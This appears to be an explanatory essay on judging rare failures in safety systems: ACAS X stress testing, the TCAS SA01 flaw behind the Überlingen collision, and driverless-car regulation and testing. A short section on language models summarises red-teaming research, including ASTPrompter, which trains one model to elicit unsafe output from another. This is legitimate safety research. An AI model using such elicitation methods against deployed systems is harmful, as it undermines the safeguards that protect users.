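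They found this difference reassuring because it agreed with earlier studies that used random sampling. But the paths are not independent, since the 28 came from only 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22. Counting starting positions is fairer and favours ACAS X more strongly, but the numbers are small. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20.

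None of these figures is a failure rate, since each depends on how long and how well the program searched. Lee and colleagues took the rates from random simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which used three sets of encounters:

| Encounter set | Simulated encounters | Near collisions with TCAS | Near collisions with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (the radar-based model) | 5,956,128 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 5,700 |
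| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 2,800 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 53 |

These are rates per encounter, and most flights involve no encounter of this kind. ACAS X had the lower rate in every set, by 17% to 54%, but its rate was more than 100 times higher in the last set than in the first. The comparison between the two systems is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of how often ACAS X will fail.

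The random simulations also contained far more failures than the search. If all encounters counted equally, the first set included about 1,000 near collisions with ACAS X. A random sample of those would show what ACAS X's typical failures look like under the model, but Lee and colleagues report only the rates. The search's 18 paths can't show this because a program selected them.

### How the researchers judged rarity

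Lee and colleagues sorted the near collisions by hand. For their examples they also gave the density of the whole path, as an "unnormalized measure of likelihood of occurrence". These are some of the cases in which ACAS X failed:

| Near collision | Density | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at over 70 feet per second | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | Operationally rare |
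| One aircraft turns fast while the other descends fast | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Operationally very unlikely |
| Two aircraft turn towards each other from an odd starting position | 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Very rare |
| Three aircraft receive conflicting messages | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | Very rare but important |
| One aircraft turns while climbing at over 80 feet per second | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Operationally very rare |

The densities cannot have decided the judgement, which is nearly the same throughout even though the highest density is about 10¹⁵ times the lowest. The researchers looked at the flights and drew on their own and their colleagues' knowledge of how pilots fly. They give no threshold for "rare" and do not estimate how often any of these events would happen. They were also not independent of the designers, since one of them, Kochenderfer, had co-written a paper that set out the design of ACAS X.

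They had good reasons not to rely on the densities. A density is not a probability, and each density here is a product with one factor for every second of flight. The density for a near collision after 36 seconds has fewer factors than the density for one after 50, so the two are not directly comparable.

The densities also leave out how likely the starting state was. The researchers fixed that state before each search, and the product includes only what happened afterwards. Suppose an aircraft is already climbing at 80 feet per second (4,800 feet per minute) when the simulation begins. That is almost twice the rate of the strongest climb advisory, but continuing the climb may be quite likely under the model. The path with the highest density may still have struck the researchers as very rare because the unusual part of the flight came before the simulation began.

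Starting positions that allow a near collision can't be very unusual under the radar-based model, because 18 of 100 random draws allowed one. But the model may generate positions that real aircraft never reach, because it can combine speeds, headings and turns in ways that appear in none of the radar records. In the case with a density of 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹, the aircraft began by heading away from each other while turning towards each other, and Lee and colleagues say it is unclear how they got there or whether they generally could. If real aircraft never reach that position, the failure is unrealistic rather than unlikely, and a density calculated from the starting position onwards would not show this.

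Estimating how often the event would happen requires knowing how often aircraft get into a starting position of that kind and how often a near collision follows. Without those two numbers, "operationally rare" remains an expert opinion. It may well be right, since few pilots climb at 4,800 feet per minute through a turn near other traffic, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the event would happen once a year or once a century.

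### Which rare failures to fix

In some of the near collisions, two aircraft in level flight were about to pass at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. Given the pilots' reaction time and the limits of the aircraft, a near collision was then unavoidable. Lee and colleagues think such encounters are even rarer than their model implies, because in a real flight a traffic alert would already have warned the pilots, and the simulation did not include the effect of these alerts.

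The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier, before either aircraft did anything dangerous. It would then also have intervened in many encounters that would have ended safely anyway. Katz and colleagues explain that unnecessary alerts distract pilots and make them trust the system less, so an alert that prevents one rare collision could contribute to others. Reducing such alerts was a main reason for replacing TCAS. In 293,101 simulated encounters, TCAS issued 252,656 alerts and ACAS X issued 121,267. ACAS X also reversed its advice about half as often. Lee and colleagues accepted the sudden manoeuvres as part of this trade-off.

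They trace some of the failures that TCAS avoids to the same choice. ACAS X tends to wait longer before it alerts, and it can wait too long if an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. A designer has to weigh those encounters against how earlier alerts would affect much more common ones.

Failures that remain after such a trade-off will usually look implausible. The designers chose the advisories in ACAS X to minimise expected cost under a model of how aircraft move, so the remaining failures are mostly in situations to which the model assigns a low probability. They look odd partly for this reason, and their oddness is reassuring only if the model is right. The tests did at least use a different model, based on radar records.

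Lee and colleagues took a different view of a fault in the three-aircraft tests. TCAS and ACAS X coordinate aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it stays level and the others pass above and below it. The search found encounters in which all three received conflicting messages. The systems then gave all three pilots the same vertical rate to follow, and the aircraft closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation.

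The developers of ACAS X already knew this could happen. Lee and colleagues call it very rare but important, and say that the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

Probability can't explain why the two failures were treated differently, because nobody had calculated it for either one. But their causes differ. When a pilot swerves at the last moment, no system has a good option. In the three-aircraft case, the pilots follow the advice, and the advice itself causes the near collision. A correction would probably also require few additional alerts, although Lee and colleagues do not discuss its drawbacks. A fault in the coordination rules could also affect other groups of three aircraft that nobody has simulated, so the rarity of the tested encounters is a weak reason to leave the fault uncorrected.

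### Evidence from outside the search

Katz and colleagues state that stress tests and estimates of failure probability provide no guarantees about a system's performance, because they may not cover every possible scenario. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has some property, can provide guarantees, but only under a set of assumptions. Lee and colleagues add that these methods scale poorly to large systems, so engineers often apply them to simplified models or to parts of the system.

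The developers of ACAS X also tested it in flight. Katz and colleagues describe two major flight tests with 279 scripted encounters, which exposed several performance problems. They also describe a nine-month evaluation in flights across the United States, which showed that the logic for traffic alerts needed changes. Lee and colleagues' search could hardly have found this problem, however long it ran, because their simulator did not model how pilots respond to traffic alerts.

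Monitoring continues once the systems are in service. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it also broadcasts the details, which regulators, researchers and airlines collect to look for weaknesses. They can then find out if an event that experts called rare is common.

Collisions are too rare to provide such feedback quickly. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet transport aircraft at about one per 650 million flight hours, which is about one every nine years at the current 75 million hours a year. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., after nine years without such an accident anywhere in the world. TCAS performed as intended, and Katz and colleagues see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters. Lee and colleagues had searched only encounters in which every aircraft carried the same system,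 so their results could not have shown how ACAS X would perform when the other aircraft had no such system.

### Use on language models

Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to language models, where the disturbances are changes to the text a model receives. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that plan actions from observations that may be noisy or unreliable. One of its two kinds of disturbance rephrases the prompt without changing its meaning. According to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), the planners included DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2, and the method was again Monte Carlo tree search.

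In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write text that leads another to continue with unsafe content. They rewarded it for both the harmfulness of the result and the likelihood of the text. The trained model elicited unsafe content much more often than the comparison methods did, using text that was only slightly less ordinary than the models' normal output. They tested small models without safety training, so the success rates are weak evidence about current commercial assistants.

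Hardy and colleagues also measure likelihood differently from the aircraft tests, which changes what "plausible" means. The radar-based model describes how pilots fly, while Hardy and colleagues use the probability that the tested model would produce the text, which may differ from the probability that a user would write it. They also divide the log probability by the length of the text. If every word has a probability of one in ten, a 10-word text has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 100-word text has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but both receive the same score. This score keeps the language natural, but it does not identify the failure most likely to occur in use.

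Two recent papers on other adaptive tests warn against treating the tests' results as failure rates. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly edits prompts to make models invent facts, and notes that success does not measure how common such errors are in real use. In *CART* (2026), a program directs its tests towards the kinds of attack that seem most promising. The paper notes that the share of tests each kind receives does not estimate how often such failures occur in the real world.

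## TCAS and Überlingen: a rare pilot response and a collision

The simulated pilots in the ACAS X tests always ended up obeying the system. TCAS, the older system, relied on a similar assumption, and by early 2000 engineers knew that it could fail badly if a pilot did the opposite of what it advised. Nobody had corrected this weakness by 1 July 2002, when a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after only one of the crews followed TCAS.

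### The weakness in version 7.0

European rules required large airliners to carry TCAS version 7.0 from 2000. The new version could reverse its advice during an encounter between two equipped aircraft, for example from "climb" to "descend". The previous version could do this only if the other aircraft had no TCAS. The designers added these reversals mainly to protect a pilot who obeyed TCAS from one who did not.

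Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same height. TCAS advises the first to climb and the second to descend, but a controller has just told the first to descend, and its pilot does so. Both aircraft are now descending together. Reversing the advice would send the second aircraft up and out of danger, but two features of version 7.0 could prevent this:

- Each system assumed that its own pilot would follow its advice. The system on the first aircraft therefore calculated that a climb would still resolve the conflict, and kept advising one while the pilot descended.
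- TCAS could not reverse its advice while the aircraft were within about 100 feet of each other vertically. Two aircraft descending at the same rate could stay that close until they collided.

Engineers at EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic safety, labelled this problem SA01.

### What engineers knew before the collision

Version 7.0 had gone through extensive testing. Chludzinski (1999) describes an evaluation that used about two million simulated encounters, based on recorded US flights, and examined the new reversals first. According to *EMOTION-7 Final Report* (Arino, 2003), a EUROCONTROL project discovered SA01 in early 2000, also by simulation. A similar scenario, in which one aircraft has no TCAS, had been discovered in 1995 with the previous version, according to *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004).

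To measure the problem, the project simulated encounters in which one pilot disobeyed TCAS and TCAS reversed its advice. Near collisions were 2.2 times as frequent as without TCAS. With reversals switched off, they were 4.2 times as frequent, so the reversals helped but often came too late. In October 2000 the project proposed a correction, CP112, which would have lowered the ratio from 2.2 to 1.3.

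The project did not consider such situations rare. It ran TCAS on about 600,000 hours of recorded French flights and concluded that an encounter leading to a reversal would occur in French airspace every two months. That figure includes reversals that work, but five real cases of SA01 had followed by March 2002, one in Japan and four in Europe.

Two of the five involved British Airways aircraft. In a paper dated June 2002, the month before the collision, EUROCONTROL used these two to estimate a rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. With 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe, that is about 59 cases a year. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two events. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, a joint European and American paper by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar from 2006, gives a 95% confidence interval that corresponds to between 7 and about 210 cases a year.

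Nobody had changed the system. Arino reports that the project spent 2000 to 2002 trying to show the US Federal Aviation Administration that the scenarios were operationally realistic and that CP112 would help. In June 2001 an FAA research centre set out to replicate the findings, and it eventually confirmed them. Chabert lists two objections to CP112. It could help in only half of the cases, because only one of the two aircraft was allowed to start a reversal, and it made matters worse in one type of simulated US encounter.

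The engineers who had found SA01 evidently had to prove that it was realistic, though neither Arino nor Chabert reports that anyone dismissed it as implausible or gives an official reason for the delay. For combinations of equipment failures, by contrast, the FAA's own guidance put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to ignore them.

### The collision

The Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing 757 was a cargo flight with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two radar screens, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his telephones.

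According to the timeline in FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed this out, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended, and they collided at 34,890 feet. TCAS never reversed its advice. The collision killed 71 people, according to the German accident report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

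According to the investigators, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the advice of TCAS. A comment published by FlightGlobal cites the accident report as saying that the technical requirements for a reversal were not met, and adds that it is hard to imagine a more appropriate situation for one. Chabert reconciles these points by saying that TCAS worked as specified but the specification did not achieve its purpose. He claims only that CP112 or its successor could have made a reversal possible, not that either would have prevented the collision.

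The Tupolev crew's operations manual ranked air traffic control above TCAS, and the investigators concluded that both crews had followed their own training. Other crews with the same training might well have responded as the Tupolev crew did, so a model that treated disobeying TCAS as an occasional random error would have underestimated the risk.

Pilots often disobeyed TCAS in other encounters too. In data from the Boston area, Zeitlin and colleagues found that most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly, and that a relatively high percentage moved in the wrong direction. In recordings from Britain and France in 2009, pilots ignored or opposed instructions to climb or descend in 26% of cases around airports and 14% at higher altitudes.

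### Estimating the collision risk

Engineers estimated how often SA01 would cause a collision by multiplying three quantities: the rate of SA01 events, the chance that an event becomes a near collision, and the chance that a near collision is an actual collision. They took the last to be one in ten.

For the second quantity, EUROCONTROL used the distances by which aircraft had missed each other in eight known events. The averages were 223 feet vertically and 4,860 feet horizontally. EUROCONTROL divided the area that counts as a near collision by the area of a rectangle with these averages as its sides:

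(100 × 500) / (223 × 4,860) ≈ 0.046.

Multiplying this by one in ten and by the rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ gives about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour.

The 2008 estimate included a second problem. TCAS sometimes announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. The combined risk was 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, more than 25 times the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophes caused by equipment.

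EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) revised these figures using recordings of 3.4 million flight hours from 2009. The recordings contained two events of each kind. One new estimate was based on these four events and the earlier ones, and another on only these four and one from 2008.

| Estimate | SA01 events per flight hour | Chance that an SA01 event ends in collision | Collisions per flight hour, both problems | Time between collisions in Europe (95% interval) |
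|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.47% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 years (2 to 5) |
| 2010, all events | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.59% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 years (5 to 11) |
| 2010, recent events | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3% | 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.5 years (4 to 28) |

The estimated risk fell by almost two-thirds when EUROCONTROL pooled the data, mainly because the first SA01 rate had been based on two events at one airline. EUROCONTROL suggests that pilots had become more aware of the problems, but also that people may have been looking for them less actively, in which case part of the fall is not real. Zeitlin and colleagues note that every monitoring programme set up to detect SA01 had found it.

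The recent estimate also depends on which events count as relevant. One of its three SA01 events involved two military transport aircraft. EUROCONTROL included this event because the aircraft were flying under procedures similar to civil ones. Excluding it would have lowered the SA01 rate by a third.

American researchers thought the 2008 figure was much too high. Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling*, found a mistake in the area calculation. EUROCONTROL had assumed that miss distances were spread evenly over a rectangle, but had set its sides equal to the average distances. The average of distances spread evenly from zero is half the maximum, so both sides should have been twice as long. Correcting this reduces the estimated chance of a near collision from 0.046 to 0.012.

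They also questioned whether the distances were evenly spread. In 133 close encounters in the United States with TCAS advisories, only 3.8% of the aircraft pairs came within 500 feet horizontally, whereas an even spread would give 10.3%. From both points, they concluded that EUROCONTROL's figure for near-collision risk was at least eight times what the US data implied.

The first correction is hard to dispute if vertical distances were evenly spread, as both analyses assumed. But SA01 arises when two aircraft climb or descend together at nearly the same height, so the spread may have been uneven. Kuchar and colleagues acknowledge that such an effect would shrink the gap between the two estimates. The second correction is weaker, since the American encounters were not selected for SA01.

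Dividing the entire 2008 estimate by eight still leaves about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than three times the tolerable rate, so the disagreement matters less to the decision than its size suggests. Collisions could not settle the question, because Überlingen was the only collision among the 14 SA01 events that EUROCONTROL knew of by 2010.

### The fix and its own rare failures

EUROCONTROL's *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (2008) gives SA01 and the wrong-way responses as the two main reasons for a new version. Version 7.1 replaces "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". For SA01, it uses an expanded form of CP112 called CP112E, which makes two changes:

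- TCAS monitors whether its own aircraft is following the advice. If not, it bases its predictions on what the aircraft is actually doing.
- TCAS can reverse its advice even if the two aircraft are at nearly the same height.

How much this helps depends on the simulated traffic. In encounters designed to produce SA01, MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that CP112E cut near collisions by 46%. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) reports a much smaller benefit in general US traffic where one pilot ignored the advice. TCAS 7.0 left 9.85% of the near-collision risk that would exist without TCAS, and version 7.1 left 9.61%. In such traffic, a pilot who ignores the advice usually does not create the geometry that version 7.1 corrects.

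Flight International reported that, in the 2008 analysis, equipping every aircraft with version 7.1 would lengthen the expected time between collisions from 3 years to 12. By EUROCONTROL's estimate, the remaining risk would therefore still have been several times the tolerable rate. US standards officials approved the new version in June 2008, almost eight years after the first proposal, and in May 2010 EUROCONTROL was still calling for its rapid introduction.

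Version 7.1 also introduced new failures. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, analysed about 8.4 million simulated encounters designed to stress-test TCAS. When one pilot ignored the advice, version 7.1 prevented 648 near collisions that occurred with version 7.0 and caused 40 new ones. When both pilots followed it, version 7.1 prevented none and caused 23.

Chludzinski judged that the 23 failures were no cause for alarm. Most involved an aircraft climbing or descending at about 5,000 feet per minute, and 21 required both aircraft to have a combination of equipment that she expected to be rare. This is another argument from implausible failures, but it is better than most because she had traced the failures to a cause and could weigh them against known benefits. Zeitlin and colleagues had also calculated that CP112E would reduce the overall risk unless pilots obeyed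 about 99% of advisories, and pilots plainly obeyed fewer than that.

Part of CP112E dealt with another fault, in which an unnecessary reversal made two pilots who were both obeying TCAS cross paths twice. This part unexpectedly worsened other encounters in which both pilots obeyed. The designers withdrew it rather than delay the rest of CP112E, because the fault it addressed had appeared only in simulations. SA01 had also appeared only in simulations when EUROCONTROL proposed CP112 in 2000.

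### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), make a general point about very small calculated risks. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its theory, its model and its arithmetic are all correct. If X is the disaster and A means that the analysis is sound, the total probability is

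P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Suppose an analysis puts the rate of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that makes the true rate 10⁻⁵. The expected rate is then

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸,

or 11 times the calculated one. Refining the calculation until it gives 10⁻¹² would barely help, because the second term would stay at 10⁻⁸. An independent check that caught nine out of ten such errors would reduce that term to 10⁻⁹.

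An error can also make a risk look too large. EUROCONTROL's collision estimate for SA01 was too high, as Kuchar helped to show two years after he co-wrote the 2006 paper that used it. But the two kinds of error do not cancel out when the calculated risk is tiny. Correcting an overestimate can lower a rate of 10⁻⁹ by at most 10⁻⁹, while correcting an underestimate can raise it ten-thousandfold. If half of the errors in the example meant that the true rate was zero, the expected rate would still be about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

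A second objection is that the argument seems to rule out confidence in any very small probability. People reasonably believe that a particular lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, even though they make arithmetical mistakes more often than that. But the argument also depends on P(X | ¬A), the probability of the event if the analysis is wrong. A mistake in calculating the odds does not make the ticket likely to win, because it is still one of millions. The argument's strength therefore depends on the reasons for thinking the risk would be high if the analysis failed, and the 10⁻⁵ in the example needs its own justification.

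The accident record can put an upper limit on the collision rate. At 14 million flight hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour would mean 140 collisions a year in Europe, so for a system already in wide use, everyone would know that the analysis was wrong. A rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, EUROCONTROL's first estimate for SA01, would mean one collision every three or four years. An error of that size could go unnoticed for years, and a new system has no accident record.

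## Driverless cars: which crashes count as reasonably foreseeable

The engineers who argued over TCAS had to decide for each encounter whether a failure was realistic enough to act on. For automated driving, regulators have written a general test into law. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an automated lane keeping system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A manufacturer therefore has to show only that any remaining crashes are ones that nobody could reasonably foresee or that a good driver could not prevent.

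### What the regulation requires

The regulation covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a lane for long periods without input from the driver. According to United Nations treaty records, it came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h. Drivers may use these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

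The regulation is much more precise about "preventable" than about "reasonably foreseeable", which does not appear in its list of definitions. For "preventable", it provides two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" human driver. Testers simulate a dangerous situation with a model driver controlling the car. If the model driver avoids the collision, the situation counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too. The system must also avoid collisions that the model driver would not, whenever it safely can.

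The models cover three situations:

- In a cut-in, a vehicle from the next lane suddenly moves in front of the automated car.
- In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and may reveal a stationary one.
- In a deceleration, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

The first model driver reacts after fixed delays. It begins to notice a cut-in or cut-out when the centre of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that vehicle's lane, since smaller movements count as normal wandering. It begins to notice a deceleration when the vehicle ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s². It then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Its braking reaches full strength, 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²), after a further 0.6 seconds.

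The model driver also has limits on what it treats as dangerous. In a cut-in, it brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds. For a cut-out, the limit is a headway of 2 seconds, meaning that the car would take 2 seconds to reach the current position of the vehicle ahead. At that headway, the model driver can avoid a stationary vehicle revealed by a cut-out and cope with a vehicle ahead that brakes at up to 1 g.

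The second model driver tries to anticipate danger by reacting once the other vehicle is moving towards its path and the gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance. It starts braking 0.75 seconds later, at up to 4 m/s² if the danger is still some way off and up to 6 m/s² if a collision is imminent.

### One cut-in under three rules

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a car in the next lane at 20 metres per second. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide, and both cars are 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long. When the gap between them is 24 metres, the slower car starts to move sideways into the automated car's lane at 1 metre per second. If nobody brakes, events unfold as follows:

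| Time since the sideways movement began | Gap | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 24 m | The second model driver detects a risk |
| 0.375 s | 20.25 m | The first model driver begins to notice |
| 0.75 s | 16.5 m | The second model driver would start braking |
| 1.15 s | 12.5 m | The other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking |
| 1.525 s | 8.75 m | The first model driver would start braking |

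To avoid a collision, each driver has to remove the closing speed of 10 metres per second before the gap reaches zero. The first model driver closes another 5.5 metres while its brakes build up to full strength, which leaves a closing speed of 7.7 metres per second. Removing that takes a further

7.7² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 3.9 metres.

The first model driver needs about 9.5 metres in total to avoid the collision but has 8.75, so it hits the other car at a relative speed of about 12 km/h, and the collision counts as unpreventable. The second model driver has 16.5 metres left when it starts braking and needs only about 14, even if it never brakes harder than 4 m/s², so the same collision counts as preventable under this model.

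The regulation gives the two models only as guidance, but it also contains a binding formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the closing speed. The first term allows for steady braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a short delay. In the example, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, and the actual time to collision is 1.25 seconds. The system therefore has to avoid a collision that the first model driver would not have avoided.

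The formula applies only if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its wheel reaches the reference point. If the car moved sideways at 2 metres per second instead of 1, its wheel would reach that point in about 0.58 seconds, and the requirement would no longer apply. It would also not apply if the other driver braked while cutting in. For these more abrupt manoeuvres, the decision depends much more on which model driver the testers choose.

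### The model drivers in real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both model drivers on cut-ins where human drivers had avoided a crash. They selected 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded the driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. They reconstructed the movements of both vehicles from video and radar, removed the human driver's braking, and reran each event with a model driver in control.

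The first model driver crashed in three of the 38 events. It braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted, with a median delay of half a second. A simulated driver who did nothing crashed in 24 of the 38 events, so the model failed in three of the 24 that required action. In all three, the other vehicle moved sideways fairly fast. The model's reaction delay is the same however abrupt the manoeuvre is, whereas people seem to respond faster when a situation is more urgent.

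The second model driver had no crashes and braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. Once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. It brakes this early because its formulas respond to even slow drift towards its lane. At the speeds in the example above, it would start to brake gently for a car 100 metres ahead that was drifting towards its lane at only 20 centimetres per second, a movement that a competent driver would normally ignore.

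The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a near-crash is by definition an event in which the driver avoided a crash. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 cut-ins from which Olleja and colleagues drew their sample were crashes. They also left out events in which the driver was distracted or steered away instead of braking. However, two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and nobody had chosen them for their skill. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were about as safe as average or somewhat less safe, so a "competent and careful" driver should have done better still.

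If regulators use the first model, they may excuse crashes that ordinary drivers would have avoided, but the second may lead them to demand more than any human could manage, because it brakes at the first small movement and has already slowed down by the time the dangerous one begins. The regulation doesn't describe that standard, though it may be an acceptable one for a machine. Olleja and colleagues tested only cut-ins, so the models may do better or worse with cut-outs and sudden braking.

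### Avoidable and unavoidable failures

A developer can also ask whether the car could have avoided a crash, whatever a human would have done. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tested this for a planner, the part of the software that decides how to drive, in simulated traffic at a junction. After each crash, they rewound the simulation by two seconds, which they assumed was the minimum reaction time, and searched for a way the car could have avoided the crash.

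They first tried up to 100 different settings of the planner. If any setting prevented the crash, they counted the crash as avoidable. If none did, they gave control of the car to a substitute program trained to estimate which action was least likely to lead to a collision. They called a crash unavoidable only if the substitute crashed too.

The other vehicles followed policies that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. In one version of the tests these policies behaved alike, and in the other they varied widely. Each row below covers 15,000 simulated drives:

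| Scene | Other drivers | Crashes | Avoidable by new settings | Avoidable only by the substitute | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across the road | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across the road | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

With varied traffic, about three-quarters of the crashes were avoidable. In one, the car in front stopped suddenly in a bend. The automated car braked, then stopped responding to the car in front because its field of attention was too narrow, accelerated and hit it. A wider field would have prevented the crash but might have caused problems in other situations. Some of the unavoidable crashes involved a car that left its course and drove aggressively at the automated one. Nishiyama and colleagues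 suggest giving such cases lower priority.

The share of unavoidable crashes depended heavily on the simulated traffic. In the first scene, 28% of crashes were unavoidable with similar drivers and 10% with varied ones, although the planner was the same. If a developer reports that most of the crashes found were unavoidable, that result may therefore reflect the simulated traffic more than the car.

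The two-second limit also affects which crashes look avoidable. In this simulation the automated car had a top speed of 2 metres per second and could brake at 1 m/s², so it could always stop within two seconds. A real car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 7.6 m/s² needs about four seconds. With a two-second limit, many motorway crashes would look unavoidable even if the car could have prevented them by slowing down slightly earlier. A longer limit would better account for cautious driving, but it would also let the substitute driver avoid the dangerous situation, so the test would provide less evidence of how the planner handles it.

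### Errors that look ordinary

ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving systems against scenarios, makes the term "foreseeable" more concrete. Testers use records of real traffic to estimate how close and how fast other vehicles are likely to cut in. If the resulting range excludes one cut-in in 100,000, a fleet that encounters a million cut-ins a day will meet about ten outside the range each day. The standard also covers disturbances of perception, such as glare, and of vehicle control, such as a slippery road.

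Perception is a particularly hard case because errors that look ordinary can cause a crash. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) showed this in simulation in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. Their system combined two planners with errors like those of a widely used program that detects vehicles using cameras and lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. They fitted a statistical model to the detector's errors on recorded drives. Before searching for failures, they adjusted the system until it had no collisions in 100 random draws from this error model in each of five driving scenarios.

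The search began by hiding a nearby vehicle from the planner completely, which usually caused a crash. The program then reduced how long the vehicle was hidden, until the planner only just crashed. Finally, it made small random changes, restoring some missing detections and adding slight errors in position and direction. It kept a change only if the overall quality of perception improved and the planner still crashed.

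In all five scenarios, the search found errors that caused a crash even though the detector performed well by standard measures. Most of these errors scored better than 99% of the detector's results on real recordings. In one left turn, the planner crashed after the detector missed a vehicle once and found it 389 times, with an average position error of 6 centimetres. Unlike an attack with altered road signs, such a failure could happen without anyone causing it, because the detector makes errors of this kind by itself.

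Under the error model, most of these sequences had a higher probability density than at least 95% of those from real recordings. But a high density does not mean that such crashes would be common, as in the structural example with 100 variables. The search kept the errors few and small, which probably raised the density.

Sadeghi and colleagues also found that the failures were relatively isolated. Most of the crashes disappeared when they added a little random noise to the errors. This suggests that each failure has a low probability, but there may be very many of them. The researchers explain that they cannot compute the total, so they could not show whether the risk was above or below an acceptable threshold. The 100 clean runs do not show this either, since a system that crashed in 2% of runs would still complete 100 in a row without a crash about one time in eight.

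### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it. Regulation No. 157 did not apply to this car or this kind of street, but its two conditions help to distinguish the impact from the dragging.

The impact is arguably both hard to foresee and hard to prevent. Few testers would think of a pedestrian being knocked into the car's path by a collision in the next lane. A car travelling at 30 km/h with the regulation's first model driver in control covers 9.6 metres before the brakes act and another 7 before it stops, so it cannot stop in time if a person lands less than about 16 metres ahead.

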